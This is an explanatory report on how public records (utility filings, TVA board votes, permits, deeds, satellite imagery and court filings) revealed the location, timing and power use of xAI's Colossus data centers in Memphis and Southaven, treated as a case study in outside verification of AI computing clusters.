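# xAI's Colossus data centers in Memphis and what public records revealed about them

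## What there was to find out, and who kept records of it

Colossus consists of two data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, that belong to xAI, Elon Musk's artificial-intelligence company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory at 3231 Paul R. Lowry Road, in the southwest of the city. xAI began converting the factory in the spring of 2024, and by early September Musk had announced a system of 100,000 AI chips. Colossus 2 is in the Whitehaven area, just north of the Mississippi state line, and has relied mainly on gas turbines across the line in Southaven for power. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it SpaceXAI.

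Could someone with no inside access have known that a very large AI cluster was being built in Memphis, how large it was, when it started and what it was computing? A government without special powers is in much the same position as a newspaper reader. Both depend on records that utilities, regulators and courts keep for their own purposes, and on images taken from above. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, chose Colossus as a case study with a wider use in mind. Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* presents such images as one way to check compliance with future international agreements on AI.

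### Clusters, training runs and megawatts

A GPU cluster is a large set of AI chips networked to share one computation. GPUs, or graphics processing units, were first made for computer graphics but also suit the arithmetic of AI. The chips exchange data constantly, so builders pack them closely into cabinets called racks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, reports in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that one current Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center.

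A training run is the continuous computation that produces an AI model, and it occupies many chips for weeks or months. Epoch AI estimates that the run behind xAI's Grok 4 took around 500 trillion trillion operations, on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that xAI first filled Colossus 1 with, and analysts convert newer chips into the number of H100s with the same speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the H100's rated speed at about 2,000 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would need 29 days for a computation of Grok 4's size, but real runs take longer because chips fall short of their rated speed. The same chips can also run experiments or answer users' questions, and a switch between these uses may not be visible from outside the building.

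Outsiders usually measure a cluster by its electricity, in megawatts. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt, which Epoch AI equates with the demand of around a million US homes. A megawatt figure means little unless one knows what it covers. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment itself uses, while total site power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. To estimate total site power, Epoch AI multiplies the GPUs' power by 1.53 for whole servers, by a further 1.14 for all the IT equipment, and by another 1.4 for the site, which makes the total about 2.44 times the GPUs' power.

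Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a dated timeline of the first site, estimates IT power at 139 megawatts in September 2024, or about 195 megawatts for the whole site after multiplying by 1.4. The head of the city's utility had told council members that xAI could use up to 150 megawatts at peak, the Memphis television station WREG reported. Only the IT figure is below that limit, so whether the estimate exceeds it depends on which figure is used. All three figures are for capacity at full load, and a site may draw less on any given day.

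### What each need leaves behind

Electricity use generates the most records. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city-owned utility, has to plan for a load of this size before connecting it. Its supplier is the federal Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), whose board votes on any load above 100 megawatts. A company can avoid much of this through on-site generation, which means making its own electricity. That electricity never passes through the utility's meters, so the utility's figures show only the minimum a site consumes. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) relays a Memphis Commercial Appeal report from August 2026 that MLGW was supplying less than 160 megawatts to the two sites together, but Epoch AI's estimates of their IT power, in its Colossus 1 timeline and its *Colossus 2*, add up to almost 1,300 megawatts.

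On-site generation normally leaves different records, because gas turbines pollute and need air permits. The diesel generators that most data centers keep for backup need them too. A permit application often gives the number and size of the machines, the owner and the building plans, but it exists only if the regulator requires a permit and the builder applies for one. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* explains that Mississippi took the view that portable turbines could run for up to a year without air permits. State officials also alleged that an xAI subsidiary had begun building a data center in Southaven without water permits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026).

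Cooling is hard to hide because racks this dense need liquid to carry off their heat, and the liquid releases it outdoors through rows of chillers or cooling towers. An analyst can count the fans on an image with a resolution of 30 centimeters per pixel or better. Epoch AI estimates IT power from the type, number and size of the units, and expects four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish 200 megawatts from 1,000, but not from 250. Cooling can also use a lot of water, which involves the utility again, or the Shelby County Water Board if a company wants its own wells. In a public presentation that August, MLGW (2024) described steering xAI away from wells and toward metered city water.

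A data center building has a deed and usually a building permit. If it goes up on open land, free satellite images also show the bare earth and then the roof. xAI started with an existing building at both addresses, so some of those early signs were missing. The first outdoor change that Epoch AI dates at Colossus 1 is an added road.

Chips leave almost no public trace because they arrive by truck, sit indoors and need no local permit. FAS accepts that satellites cannot see them, and cites a 2024 warning from the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz that the number and type of chips are hard to determine from images. FAS disagrees with them only about how useful the visible equipment is as substitute evidence.

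### The record-keepers

| Who kept the record | What it covered | How the public could get it |
|---|---|---|
| MLGW | Electricity, gas and water for the Memphis sites; bills | Fact sheets, public meetings, records requests |
| TVA | Board votes on loads above 100 megawatts | Board papers and press releases |
| Shelby County Health Department (SCHD) | Air permits in Memphis | Permit files, hearings, records requests |
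| Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) | Air and water permits in Southaven; letters and emails with the company | Permit files, hearings, records requests |
| Deed, planning and building offices | Owners, acreage, site plans | Public registers, council and planning meetings |
| Courts | Complaints, exhibits, sworn statements | Case dockets |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission | SpaceX's 2026 prospectus, the disclosure a company files before selling shares | Online publication |
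| Satellite companies | Dated images of both sites | Free archives or purchase |

No single organization had all the information. MLGW, the utility, opens its fact sheet (2024) by saying that it cannot speak for xAI, the Greater Memphis Chamber of Commerce, the city, the planning division, the local economic development agency or the health department. A resident with questions about turbines and water had to ask different offices.

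The law also required fewer public decisions than one might expect. In July 2024, four local groups wrote to TVA's board, objecting among other things that xAI's request for electricity lacked local approvals (Memphis coalition, 2024). Three days later, MLGW's general counsel replied that TVA could consider the request without approval from MLGW's board or the city council (Sink, 2024). On that reading, TVA's vote was the only formal decision on the supply that had to be made in public. According to the Kentucky public broadcaster LPM (2024), the vote took place on 7 November 2024. That was about nine weeks after the date Epoch AI gives for the first 100,000 chips.

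Reporters can get satellite images without waiting for an official to release them. FAS gives prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, which a local newspaper can afford. Drones capture more detail from closer up, and a thermal camera can show whether a machine is hot and therefore running. The newsroom Floodlight used this method to examine the Southaven plant in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026).

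### Published, released on request, or never written down

Some records were published without anyone requesting them, but even accurate ones could be of little use alone. On 20 August 2026, TVA (2026) listed "Approved Load Greater than 100 megawatts" among its board's actions, without giving the customer, place or amount. The Commercial Appeal identified the customer as MZX Tech LLC, an xAI affiliate that owns the Colossus 2 site. Affiliate names also complicate property searches. The city documents behind *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (Strebig, 2026) use the name MZX Tech, so a search for "xAI" could miss the deal.

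Musk's own posts are the quickest of the unprompted disclosures and the hardest to check. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that he announced the two data centers at the end of October 2026. On 29 November he wrote that a connection to TVA would bring Colossus 2 almost a gigawatt of additional power, but Voltgrid News found no statement from TVA or MLGW to support the figure. Focal News published *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) two days after his post.

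Other records came out because somebody filed a public records request, a formal demand under state or federal law that an agency hand over documents it holds. Requests can work quickly. Within about a week of the project's announcement in June 2024, The Daily Memphian's *Where will xAI rank among Memphis water users?* (2024) drew on utility information obtained under the Tennessee Public Records Act. Correspondence can reveal more than a finished permit. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) is based on emails from regulators, which contained a turbine count that the company had not given. However, requesters must already know there is something to ask about. Very few people did before the announcement, and even at the press conference the chamber's head declined to give the location, citing "global security concerns", according to Michigan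 Public (2024).

Disputes created records that would not otherwise exist. After the NAACP, the civil rights organization, sued over the Southaven turbines in April 2026, the Justice Department moved to intervene on xAI's side. Gaffney describes the sworn declaration that accompanied the motion, in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer discussed Grok's importance to national security. That November, Mississippi's permit board held a two-day evidentiary hearing on the plant's permanent turbines, which Ireland (2026) covers in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*.

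The remaining facts did not have to appear in any public document. Deeds, air permits and electricity bills don't list the number of chips in a hall, the model being trained or the day a training run began. Private contracts aren't public either. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, agreed to use more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, the companies did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Anthropic did announce the deal, but Epoch AI warns that even a perfect analysis of a data center can fail to show who uses it.

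### Three tests for a record

The value of any of these records to an outsider depends on what it showed, how late it came and what it omitted.

"What it showed" means what the record supports without the company's help. A row of chillers, for example, supports an estimate of power, but estimating the number of chips takes further assumptions. Lateness is the time between the event and the first day a member of the public could have obtained the record, whatever date is printed on it. Satellite images date the road at Colossus 1 to about six weeks before the announcement, but hardly anyone outside the project had a reason to look at that factory then. Such images are excellent for dating events afterward but much weaker as a warning. Omissions matter most when a record looks complete, such as a utility's supply figure for a site that generates most of its own electricity.

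### Chronology of the two sites

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Musk settles on Memphis. |
| 24 April 2024 | Work begins at the factory with an added road, by Epoch AI's timeline. |
| 5 June 2024 | The Greater Memphis Chamber announces the project. |
| 2 September 2024 | Colossus 1 reaches 100,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI estimates. |
| 7 November 2024 | TVA's board approves xAI's electricity supply, LPM reports. |
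| 17 February 2025 | Colossus 1 reaches 200,000 chips, by Epoch AI's timeline. |
| 28 February 2025 | Land clearing begins at Colossus 2, by Epoch AI's timeline. |
| July 2025 | SCHD issues the turbine permit that Epoch AI lists as a source for Colossus 1. |
| October 2025 | The first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 come online, Epoch AI believes. |
| 13 January 2026 | Colossus 2 has 239 megawatts of IT power, Epoch AI estimates. |
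| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI. |
| April 2026 | The NAACP sues over the Southaven turbines. |
| 6 May 2026 | Anthropic and SpaceX announce their agreement on Colossus 1. |
| June 2026 | SpaceX sells shares to the public; days later the Justice Department moves to intervene in the NAACP's suit, Gaffney reports. |
| 15 June 2026 | Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts of IT power, Epoch AI estimates. |
| July 2026 | MDEQ and the company agree that the temporary turbines will go by July 2027, Strebig reports. |
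| 20 August 2026 | TVA's board approves a load above 100 megawatts for MZX Tech. |
| 1 September 2026 | Southaven approves the design of a further data center, Strebig reports. |
| 9–10 November 2026 | Mississippi's permit board upholds the permit for 41 permanent turbines, Ireland reports. |
| 29 November 2026 | Musk says that Colossus 2 is being connected to TVA's grid. |
| 1 December 2026 | Focal News reports that Colossus 2 is drawing power from TVA. |

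## How the Memphis site was chosen before the public knew

Electrolux, the Swedish appliance maker, halted production at its Memphis plant in June 2022 and sold the building at the end of 2023. The buyer was an affiliate of Phoenix Investors, a Milwaukee firm that renovates former factories and leases them out. Surrett (2023) reported the sale in The Daily Memphian on 26 December, in *Former Electrolux plant bought by Milwaukee group*. The next day, a press release from Phoenix Investors (2023) gave the address and the floor area, 785,000 square feet, and offered the building for immediate lease. It also listed a cooling tower and heavy power feeds, which a data center needs, though Phoenix was hoping for another manufacturer as a tenant.

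xAI had decided that it could not put up a building of its own. In a video from February 2025, which NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals 'why Memphis' for xAI supercomputer* quotes, Musk describes looking for a factory that was vacant but still in good shape. In Memphis the company dealt with the Greater Memphis Chamber, a privately funded nonprofit that recruits businesses to the area. Gwyn Fisher, the chamber's chief economic development officer, told WREG that on 3 March 2024 xAI wanted to be running by 1 June, which left 90 days. Fisher had been showing the plant to many companies, and said that MLGW's ability to supply electricity sealed the deal.

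The date xAI chose Memphis is harder to establish. The Greater Memphis Chamber's announcement, *Velocity Meets Potency* (2024), credits the chamber's staff with rallying partners in less than three weeks. If that period began on 3 March, xAI had probably chosen Memphis by about 24 March. Other accounts also point to March. Quartz reported that the chamber's president, Ted Townsend, said in June that Musk and xAI had been making plans with Memphis officials since March. xAI's *Why we chose Memphis* says the company arrived that month, and *Former Electrolux facility to house one of the world's largest supercomputers* (Ritter and Kirk, 2025) says xAI had leased the factory by then. All of these accounts date from the announcement or later.

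### What an outsider could have seen that spring

The lease would have revealed the project, but it was a private contract. Ritter and Kirk described the lease a year later, when it won an award from CoStar, a property-data company. The parties still did not disclose the price.

xAI also worked through an affiliate, CTC Property LLC. Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI looking to lease new property in Memphis* relays a Commercial Appeal report from October 2024 that CTC dates from March of that year. CTC also applied for the factory's certificate of occupancy, the local permission to use a building. Teslarati gives no date for the application, so it may have come after the announcement. Company registers are public, but CTC's name gave no hint of xAI.

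The new road that Epoch AI dates to 24 April already existed that day, so work may have begun somewhat earlier. It could have served a warehouse or an assembly plant as easily as a data center. Flight logs were also ambiguous, because they identify the aircraft but not the reason for the trip. Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024), a story by NPR, notes that Musk's private jet had flown to and from the city twice a month since xAI's arrival.

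The Information reported on 26 May that xAI's supercomputer would be ready by August 2025, according to The Daily Memphian's *The xAI gigafactory could be ready this summer or fall*. The report implied that xAI needed a large building, but someone who had also read the Phoenix release had no particular reason to connect the company with the large building in the release that needed a tenant. Job advertisements did connect xAI with Memphis. WREG counted seven local openings on the company's careers page after the announcement, including one for a "Protective Intelligence Lead", but did not say when they had been posted.

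| Trace | Date | Did it name xAI? | Could the public see it then? | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the factory to Phoenix | December 2023 | No | Yes | The Daily Memphian, at once, as a property story |
| Lease to xAI | By March 2024 | Unknown | No | Ritter and Kirk, in March 2025 |
| Formation of CTC Property LLC | March 2024 | No | Yes, in a company register | The Commercial Appeal, by October 2024 |
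| Application for a certificate of occupancy | Unknown | CTC was the applicant | Yes, once CTC had filed it | The Commercial Appeal, by October 2024 |
| New road at the factory | By 24 April 2024 | No | Probably, from a satellite company | Epoch AI, afterward |
| Flights by Musk's jet | From the spring of 2024 | No | Yes, in flight logs | NPR, by September 2024 |
| The Information's report | 26 May 2024 | Yes | Yes | The Daily Memphian cited it in June |
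| Memphis job advertisements | Summer 2024 | Yes | Yes | WREG, after the announcement |

Word was getting around all the same, and WREG mentions "days of rumor and speculation" before the chamber spoke.

### The announcement of 5 June

According to Michigan Public, the chamber, Mayor Paul Young and representatives of MLGW and TVA knew about the project before the public did. MLGW's spokeswoman told NPR that the utility officials briefed on the project had signed nondisclosure agreements, which NPR says Forbes first reported. The agreements bound employees of a city-owned utility, who were in the best position to tell the city council how the project would affect power and water.

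Council member Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, whose district includes the factory, heard about the project from the television news on the evening of 5 June. Other council members and community leaders told NPR they had found out that day or the night before. It is less clear when the county knew. In the chamber's release, County Mayor Lee Harris says the health department and the planning office had played "a significant role", while NPR reports that the news caught environmental agencies off guard. The release does not say when those departments became involved. Harris told a local television station the same day that the county needed to negotiate the best deal it could, as if the terms were still open.

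The chamber's release said xAI "would occupy a former manufacturing facility", pending approval from TVA and from the Economic Development Growth Engine (EDGE), the development agency for Memphis and Shelby County. Musk confirmed the news on X with one word, "True". Townsend would not give the address, but the release thanked the building's owners, Phoenix Investors, by name. ABC24's *'True,' says Elon Musk* (2024) noted that Phoenix owned only a handful of properties in Memphis, including the old Electrolux site. *The Early Word* (Phillips, 2024) named the plant in The Daily Memphian at 6:17 the next morning. The location had stayed out of the news for three months, but reporters found it less than a day after learning the landlord's name.

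### The reasons for secrecy and the residents' complaint

A press release made the building so easy to identify that Townsend's appeal to global security is hard to accept. A commercial motive seems more likely, since other companies had been looking at the same plant and xAI was in a hurry. This is an inference, because Musk and xAI did not answer NPR's questions. On its page about choosing Memphis, xAI gives no reason for confidentiality and says its team worked closely with local elected officials throughout.

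The chamber also argued that a private business had no obligation to seek the community's views. The law did not require xAI to do so when choosing the site. An investigation by ProPublica and the Memphis newsroom MLK50 explains that the factory was already zoned for industry and xAI took no tax incentives, so the project needed no review by elected officials. Presumably that is also why the EDGE approval mentioned in the June release never led to a public review of the project. The state issued a permit for construction and stormwater at the site, but Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Data Centers* explains that the department reviews such parts of a project and does not approve a data center as a whole.

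On the evening of the announcement, Memphis Community Against Pollution and two other organizations welcomed the investment but asked for transparent reporting and a binding agreement on community benefits, ABC24 reported. In September, KeShaun Pearson, the president of Memphis Community Against Pollution, told NPR that xAI did not think residents "even valuable enough to have a conversation with". ProPublica later counted at least 12 invitation-only meetings about xAI at the chamber and none open to the public. Residents' only chance to hear from the company in person was a health department hearing in April 2025, where an xAI executive read a statement and left before the public comments.

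Bobby White, the chamber's chief government affairs officer, answered that the company had essentially followed the existing rules and that anyone who wanted different behavior should work to change the policy. That is a fair defense of how xAI picked its site, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because those rules were the reason residents had no say.

When NPR later asked MLGW for its seven contracts with xAI, the utility told it to file a public records request. NPR did, and the utility refused, saying the requester was not a citizen of Tennessee. A foreign government's analyst could expect the same answer and would need a Tennessean to file the request.

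### How far behind the public was

The announcement came 94 days after xAI's approach on 3 March. It came 73 days after 24 March, which was probably the latest date the site could have been chosen, and at least 42 days after the new road. Epoch AI estimates that the first 100,000 chips were running on 2 September, 89 days after the announcement. The public in Memphis therefore knew about the project for slightly less than half of the six months between the first approach and a working cluster.

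People still disagree about when construction began. Musk's claim that the job took 122 days implies a start in early May. Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, told Musk in a letter that construction began in June 2024, the month of the announcement. The April satellite image is better evidence than either because it shows a road already in place, though Musk may have been counting from a later step, such as the work indoors.

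The completion date leaked before the start date did. In the week after the announcement, a person familiar with the matter told The Daily Memphian that the site could be ready eight to 12 months earlier than expected. Relative to the August 2025 date reported by The Information, that meant between August and December 2024, which turned out to be right. An outsider who trusted the source had nearly three months' warning of the completion.

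### Later filings under the affiliate's name

After the summer of 2024, reporters knew the site's address, and by October they also knew the affiliate's name. One of the first filings they followed was for a plant that would clean the city's wastewater for use in cooling. A fact sheet from the Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation (2025) dates the preliminary discussions to 18 September 2024. *XAI applies for permits for greywater facility* (Hardiman, 2024) reported on the plant two weeks later. The state did not formally notify the public until 15 April 2025, almost seven months after the discussions.

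The state then scheduled hearings because several people had asked for them. The Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2025) lists CTC Properties LLC as the applicant and the xAI Colossus data center as a customer, which ties the affiliate to the company. The notice is much less useful for judging the size of the cluster, because a TVA power plant and a steel mill were to share the water and it does not give each customer's share. The plant could produce up to 13 million gallons a day, while xAI had said in 2024 that it needed 1 million. xAI's claim that the plant would protect about 4.745 billion gallons of the local aquifer a year is 13 million multiplied by 365, which assumes full output every day for all three customers.

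In February 2025 the city council approved the sale of 13 acres to xAI for $820,000 for the water reuse plant. Memphis Flyer later reported that the state had issued the operating permit to CTC. Construction began in September 2025 and stalled in April 2026, according to Baxtel, a data-center directory. The city says the company has promised to resume by the first quarter of 2027. E&E News' *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms* reports that MLGW's chief executive said the utility had told xAI in their first conversation that the plant would probably cost $200 million, while xAI hoped to spend $80 million.

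CTC's next deal was for land. *XAI approved to lease 552 acres in Southwest Memphis for expansion* (Surrett, 2024) reported on 4 October 2024 that xAI was set to lease the site through CTC. Because EDGE owned the land, the terms came before a public board. The lease was for 21 years at $1.65 million a year, rising 2.5 percent annually, with an option to buy. It did not state what xAI would do there. More than four months later, *Here's what xAI could use 552 acres for* (The Daily Memphian, 2025) still treated the purpose as an open question and suggested a solar farm. Accounts of CTC's identity also varied. Surrett calls it a California company, Teslarati places it in Nashville, and the state's notice writes "Properties" for "Property".

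The second data center site came to light faster than the first. Hardiman's *Colossus* describes contractors felling rows of pines near the Mississippi line in late February 2025, in front of an empty warehouse at 5420 Tulane Road that xAI had been pursuing for months. The public did not yet know what the warehouse was for. On 7 March CTC bought several parcels there for almost $80 million, and WREG found the transfer in property records the same day. The Greater Memphis Chamber also announced the purchase that day, but its *Expansion follows December announcement of supercomputer growth and tech partnership ecosystem* gives neither the street nor the affiliate. Epoch AI dates the start of clearing to 28 February, which puts one week between visible work and public knowledge, compared with at least six weeks at the first site. The deed could not have alerted the public before clearing began,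 because the land had not yet changed hands.

Filings from 2026 describe the buildings in more detail, but not what they contain. In March, Teslarati reported plans for a four-story building of about 312,000 square feet beside Colossus 2, with no stated function. That same month, Hardiman (2026) reported the tax appraisal of the two data centers in *XAI properties appraised at $3.5 billion, documents show*. The $3.5 billion total is just over a quarter of the $12.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates as the capital cost of Colossus 1 alone, so anyone estimating computing capacity from tax values would have been far off.

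The deed to the first building, Colossus 1, was the last to change. Phoenix, a Milwaukee landlord, had paid $35 million for the property in 2023, according to CoStar News, and remained the owner of record until a SpaceX affiliate bought it. In May 2026, CoStar News' *Musk's rocket firm buys Memphis data center for AI projects* (2026) reported from public records that the affiliate had paid $185 million.

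## Electricity requests to the Memphis utility and the TVA

xAI's requests for electricity gave a first idea of how much computing would go into its buildings, before the machine was running. Deeds and leases had shown only where the buildings were. Doug McGowen, the chief executive of MLGW, had given the city council a peak figure of 150 megawatts. The same figure appeared in the letter that the Memphis coalition sent to TVA's board on 29 July 2024, five weeks before the date on which Epoch AI thinks the first 100,000 chips were ready. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, cites expert estimates that 100,000 GPUs need about 155 megawatts. Anyone who knew roughly how much power a GPU takes could have estimated the size of the first phase from the letter.

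### How a large load gets onto the grid

MLGW treats any request for 5 megawatts or more as a large load. Before MLGW connects such a customer, it and TVA each require a system impact study. The customer pays for these studies, which assess whether the new load would make supply less reliable for everyone else. In a public update on its dealings with xAI, MLGW (2025) adds that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission sets and enforces the procedure.

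MLGW's 2024 fact sheet, *xAi Project Quick Facts*, lists four conditions for supplying the 150 megawatts. TVA's board had to approve the load. A 161-kilovolt transmission line needed $1.7 million of improvements, and the factory needed a new substation to lower the line's voltage to a usable level. xAI also had to enroll in demand response, a program in which customers agree to cut their consumption when the grid is strained.

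xAI chose to build the substation itself. MLGW has described this as work at the company's expense, which is true only at the outset. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, explains that MLGW pays xAI monthly rebates until the company has recovered its costs, and then takes over the substation. MLGW's defense is that xAI's electricity bills will bring in enough revenue to cover this, and that it treats other customers the same way.

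Demand response was the condition that mattered most to TVA. Saad's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* reported that Jeff Lyash, then TVA's chief executive, said xAI had committed to installing Megapacks, Tesla's large batteries, and to showing that it could reduce its load within 30 minutes of a request. xAI may have been willing to go further. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Hardiman, for *TVA board to vote on powering xAI*, that xAI planned to stop drawing power from the grid if TVA's system came under stress. A company with batteries and generators can do that without switching off its chips, so a drop in its grid supply would not show whether the computing had stopped.

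The 100-megawatt rule covers only the electricity that TVA supplies. A customer can draw up to 100 megawatts without a board vote and add any amount of its own generation. MLGW said in its update that it had no authority over xAI's turbines either, which it described as "behind the meter", meaning on the customer's side of the point where the utility measures its supply.

Neither utility thought it could turn xAI down. MLGW wrote in its fact sheet that the law forbids it to refuse service "which can reasonably be demanded and furnished". Lyash told reporters that TVA had an obligation to serve MLGW, its largest customer, and could decide only when and under what conditions. The two utilities disagreed about who had made the request. MLGW's general counsel, Sink (2024), told TVA's board in the letter of 1 August that MLGW had made no request on xAI's behalf, but in November Lyash justified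 the approval by saying that TVA could not deny MLGW's request. Each description is partly accurate, since xAI buys from MLGW and MLGW buys from TVA. The approval went to a public vote, but the people voting regarded the question as already settled.

### From 8 to 150 megawatts at Colossus 1

Tom's Hardware reports that the site had only 8 megawatts of grid power when it opened in July 2024. MLGW was already planning to add circuit breakers to the substation that had served Electrolux, to raise its capacity to 50 megawatts. WREG gave a target date of 1 August and a cost of $760,000. A 50-megawatt connection was still well under TVA's threshold for requiring a board vote.

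MLGW's fact sheet is undated. It describes the 50-megawatt upgrade as still to come, which suggests that MLGW wrote it in midsummer, and it was public by 3 October, when WKNO's *Utility Usage and Pollution Concerns Over xAI Facility* (2024) reported its release. MLGW says in the first line that xAI "is operating" at the factory. A reader could have concluded that xAI was already running equipment there on a grid connection of at most 50 megawatts while it waited for three times as much. The grid could have covered little more than a third of the 139 megawatts of IT power that Epoch AI estimates for September 2024, and gas turbines made up the difference.

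The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal group that wrote to TVA for the four local organizations, had argued that xAI would take five percent of MLGW's daily load. In a letter that summer, Sink called this erroneous because MLGW distributes electricity and does not generate it, but offered no other percentage. Sink also assured the board that other customers would notice no effect once the upgrades were in place. Sink copied the letter to SELC, the city council and several federal officials, but opponents could not check the assurance because it relied on two MLGW engineering studies whose results, Sink wrote, "are confidential under federal law".

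TVA's board approved the power agreement for xAI's facility on 7 November 2024 at Murray State University in Kentucky. TVA officials said that xAI had "met or exceeded" MLGW's conditions, including energy storage and recycled water, Memphis Flyer reported. That description was generous, because TVA chief executive Jeff Lyash conceded at the same meeting that TVA knew only what the water plant was intended to do, and xAI was to demonstrate its ability to shed load "when the facility is complete". The water plant project stalled in April 2026. Two board members, Beth Geer and Michelle Moore, spoke about pollution in the neighborhood. SELC's *TVA dismisses community concerns, approves power agreement for controversial xAI facility* (2024) reports opponents' complaints that the site was already making the air worse.

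Colossus was already running when the TVA board voted. West Kentucky Star's *TVA board meets in Murray; approves more power for Musk supercomputer* reported this and named temporary gas turbines as the source of the power. Computing had begun more than nine weeks before the vote, so the vote date can't be treated as the earliest possible start date. The rule was not designed to detect computing, so it had not failed. Lyash declined to predict how xAI would use its own generation after the grid supply arrived, "because we don't control it".

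McGowen told the city council on 7 January 2025, after the approval, that MLGW was still working on the substation and the line, according to Mathews (2025) in *xAI could have power problems in Memphis*. Fortune (2025) reported that temporary generators were supplying power in the meantime. On 5 May, MLGW reported that the site had its 150 megawatts, 8 through the old substation and 142 through the new one. The full grid supply therefore arrived between four and eight months after the first 100,000 chips.

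### The request for another 150 megawatts

At the January council meeting, McGowen also said that xAI had asked for another 150 megawatts at the same site. MLGW had only begun to review the request, and McGowen said it was uncertain "when or if that load will come online". A month earlier, xAI had told a chamber luncheon that Colossus would grow to about 1 million GPUs. That implied a need for far more than 150 megawatts, but McGowen said xAI had given MLGW no details of how much power the expansion would take. For an outsider, the request was a better guide to the near future than the announcement, because xAI had to pay for studies to pursue it.

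By May 2025 MLGW and TVA had finished those studies and xAI was paying for a second new substation, but TVA's board had not yet voted. MLGW expected to deliver the power by December. The board voted on 11 February 2026, 400 days after McGowen's disclosure. At least part of the wait was unrelated to xAI. Two days before the meeting, Axios' *TVA pledges to tackle "electric rate fairness" as data center demand surges* (2026) reported that the board had lacked a quorum, the minimum number of members needed to act, until the Senate approved four new members.

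WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants* reports, near the end, that the board authorized up to 150 additional megawatts of firm power for xAI through MLGW. Firm power is electricity that the supplier commits to have available, as opposed to whatever is spare. The decision was easy to miss. The official notice of the meeting, TVA's *Sunshine Act Meetings* (2026), lists the agenda item as "Load Greater than 100 MWs", with no customer or place. TVA filed the notice at 4:15 on a Friday afternoon, and the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, was due to publish it on Tuesday 10 February, the day of the public comment session. Speakers had to register beforehand. TVA's recap after the meeting (2026) is about keeping two coal plants open and does not mention xAI. TVA's archive also offers minutes and a video, but a Memphis resident would have needed a reason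 to open them.

The vote brought the approved total to 300 megawatts. But six months later, in August, MLGW was still supplying less than 160 megawatts to the two Memphis sites, according to a Commercial Appeal figure cited by Voltgrid News. Either the extra power had not arrived or xAI was barely using it. An estimate that took the 300 megawatts approved in February as Colossus 1's grid supply would still have been nearly twice the actual figure, or more, in August.

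### Colossus 2 and the direct connection to TVA

MLGW's May 2025 update is also the most useful grid record for Colossus 2. xAI had first asked MLGW for 260 megawatts at Tulane Road. MLGW did not study that request, and the two had since discussed options ranging "from 260MW to 1.1GW". MLGW published the update two months after xAI bought the land. The upper end of the range was close to what xAI later built. Thirteen months after the update, Epoch AI's estimate for the site reached 946 megawatts of IT power.

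MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025), another version of the same document with much the same wording, omits the range and states only that xAI had yet to submit a final request for Tulane Road. Because this version is undated, readers cannot tell whether MLGW added the range later or removed it. An analyst who saved only this version would have had no figure for Tulane Road, the larger of the two data centers.

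MLGW also said in May 2025 that it was not supplying significant power to Tulane Road or studying a request to do so. Utility power remained a poor guide to activity at the site. Epoch AI believes 110,000 chips came online at Colossus 2 that October, powered by xAI's own plant. If Colossus 1 was drawing its full 150 megawatts from MLGW in August 2026, that left less than 10 megawatts for Colossus 2, or about one percent of the IT power Epoch AI had estimated for it in June.

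xAI eventually bypassed MLGW. Hardiman's *SpaceXAI asks for more power* reported in August 2026 that the company had asked TVA to supply Colossus 2, the largest data center in Memphis, directly. TVA's board considered the request at a public meeting in Memphis on 20 August. TVA's *Sunshine Act Meetings* (2026) notice for that day again lists only "Load Greater than 100 MW", without naming the company or the data center. The Federal Register was to publish the notice two days before the vote.

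According to Voltgrid News, TVA official Dan Pratt told the Commercial Appeal that the affiliate MZX Tech would become a direct TVA customer and build the transmission lines and transformers. He said it would pay a new data center rate, adopted by the board the same day, that is about 10 percent higher for sites above 5 megawatts. TVA did not disclose the terms, and its published wording would fit a load of either 101 or 1,000 megawatts.

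Musk gave his figure of almost a gigawatt on 29 November, in a post that put the connection "at half a megavolt" (500 kilovolts). That is about three times the voltage of the line that MLGW had upgraded for Colossus 1. Voltgrid News notes that Musk wrote of "connecting" the site, which leaves open whether current was flowing yet. TVA then replied on X with "Welcome aboard, SpaceX" and a sentence about large-scale battery storage keeping the grid reliable. Focal News quotes the reply in its 1 December report that Colossus 2 was drawing power from TVA.

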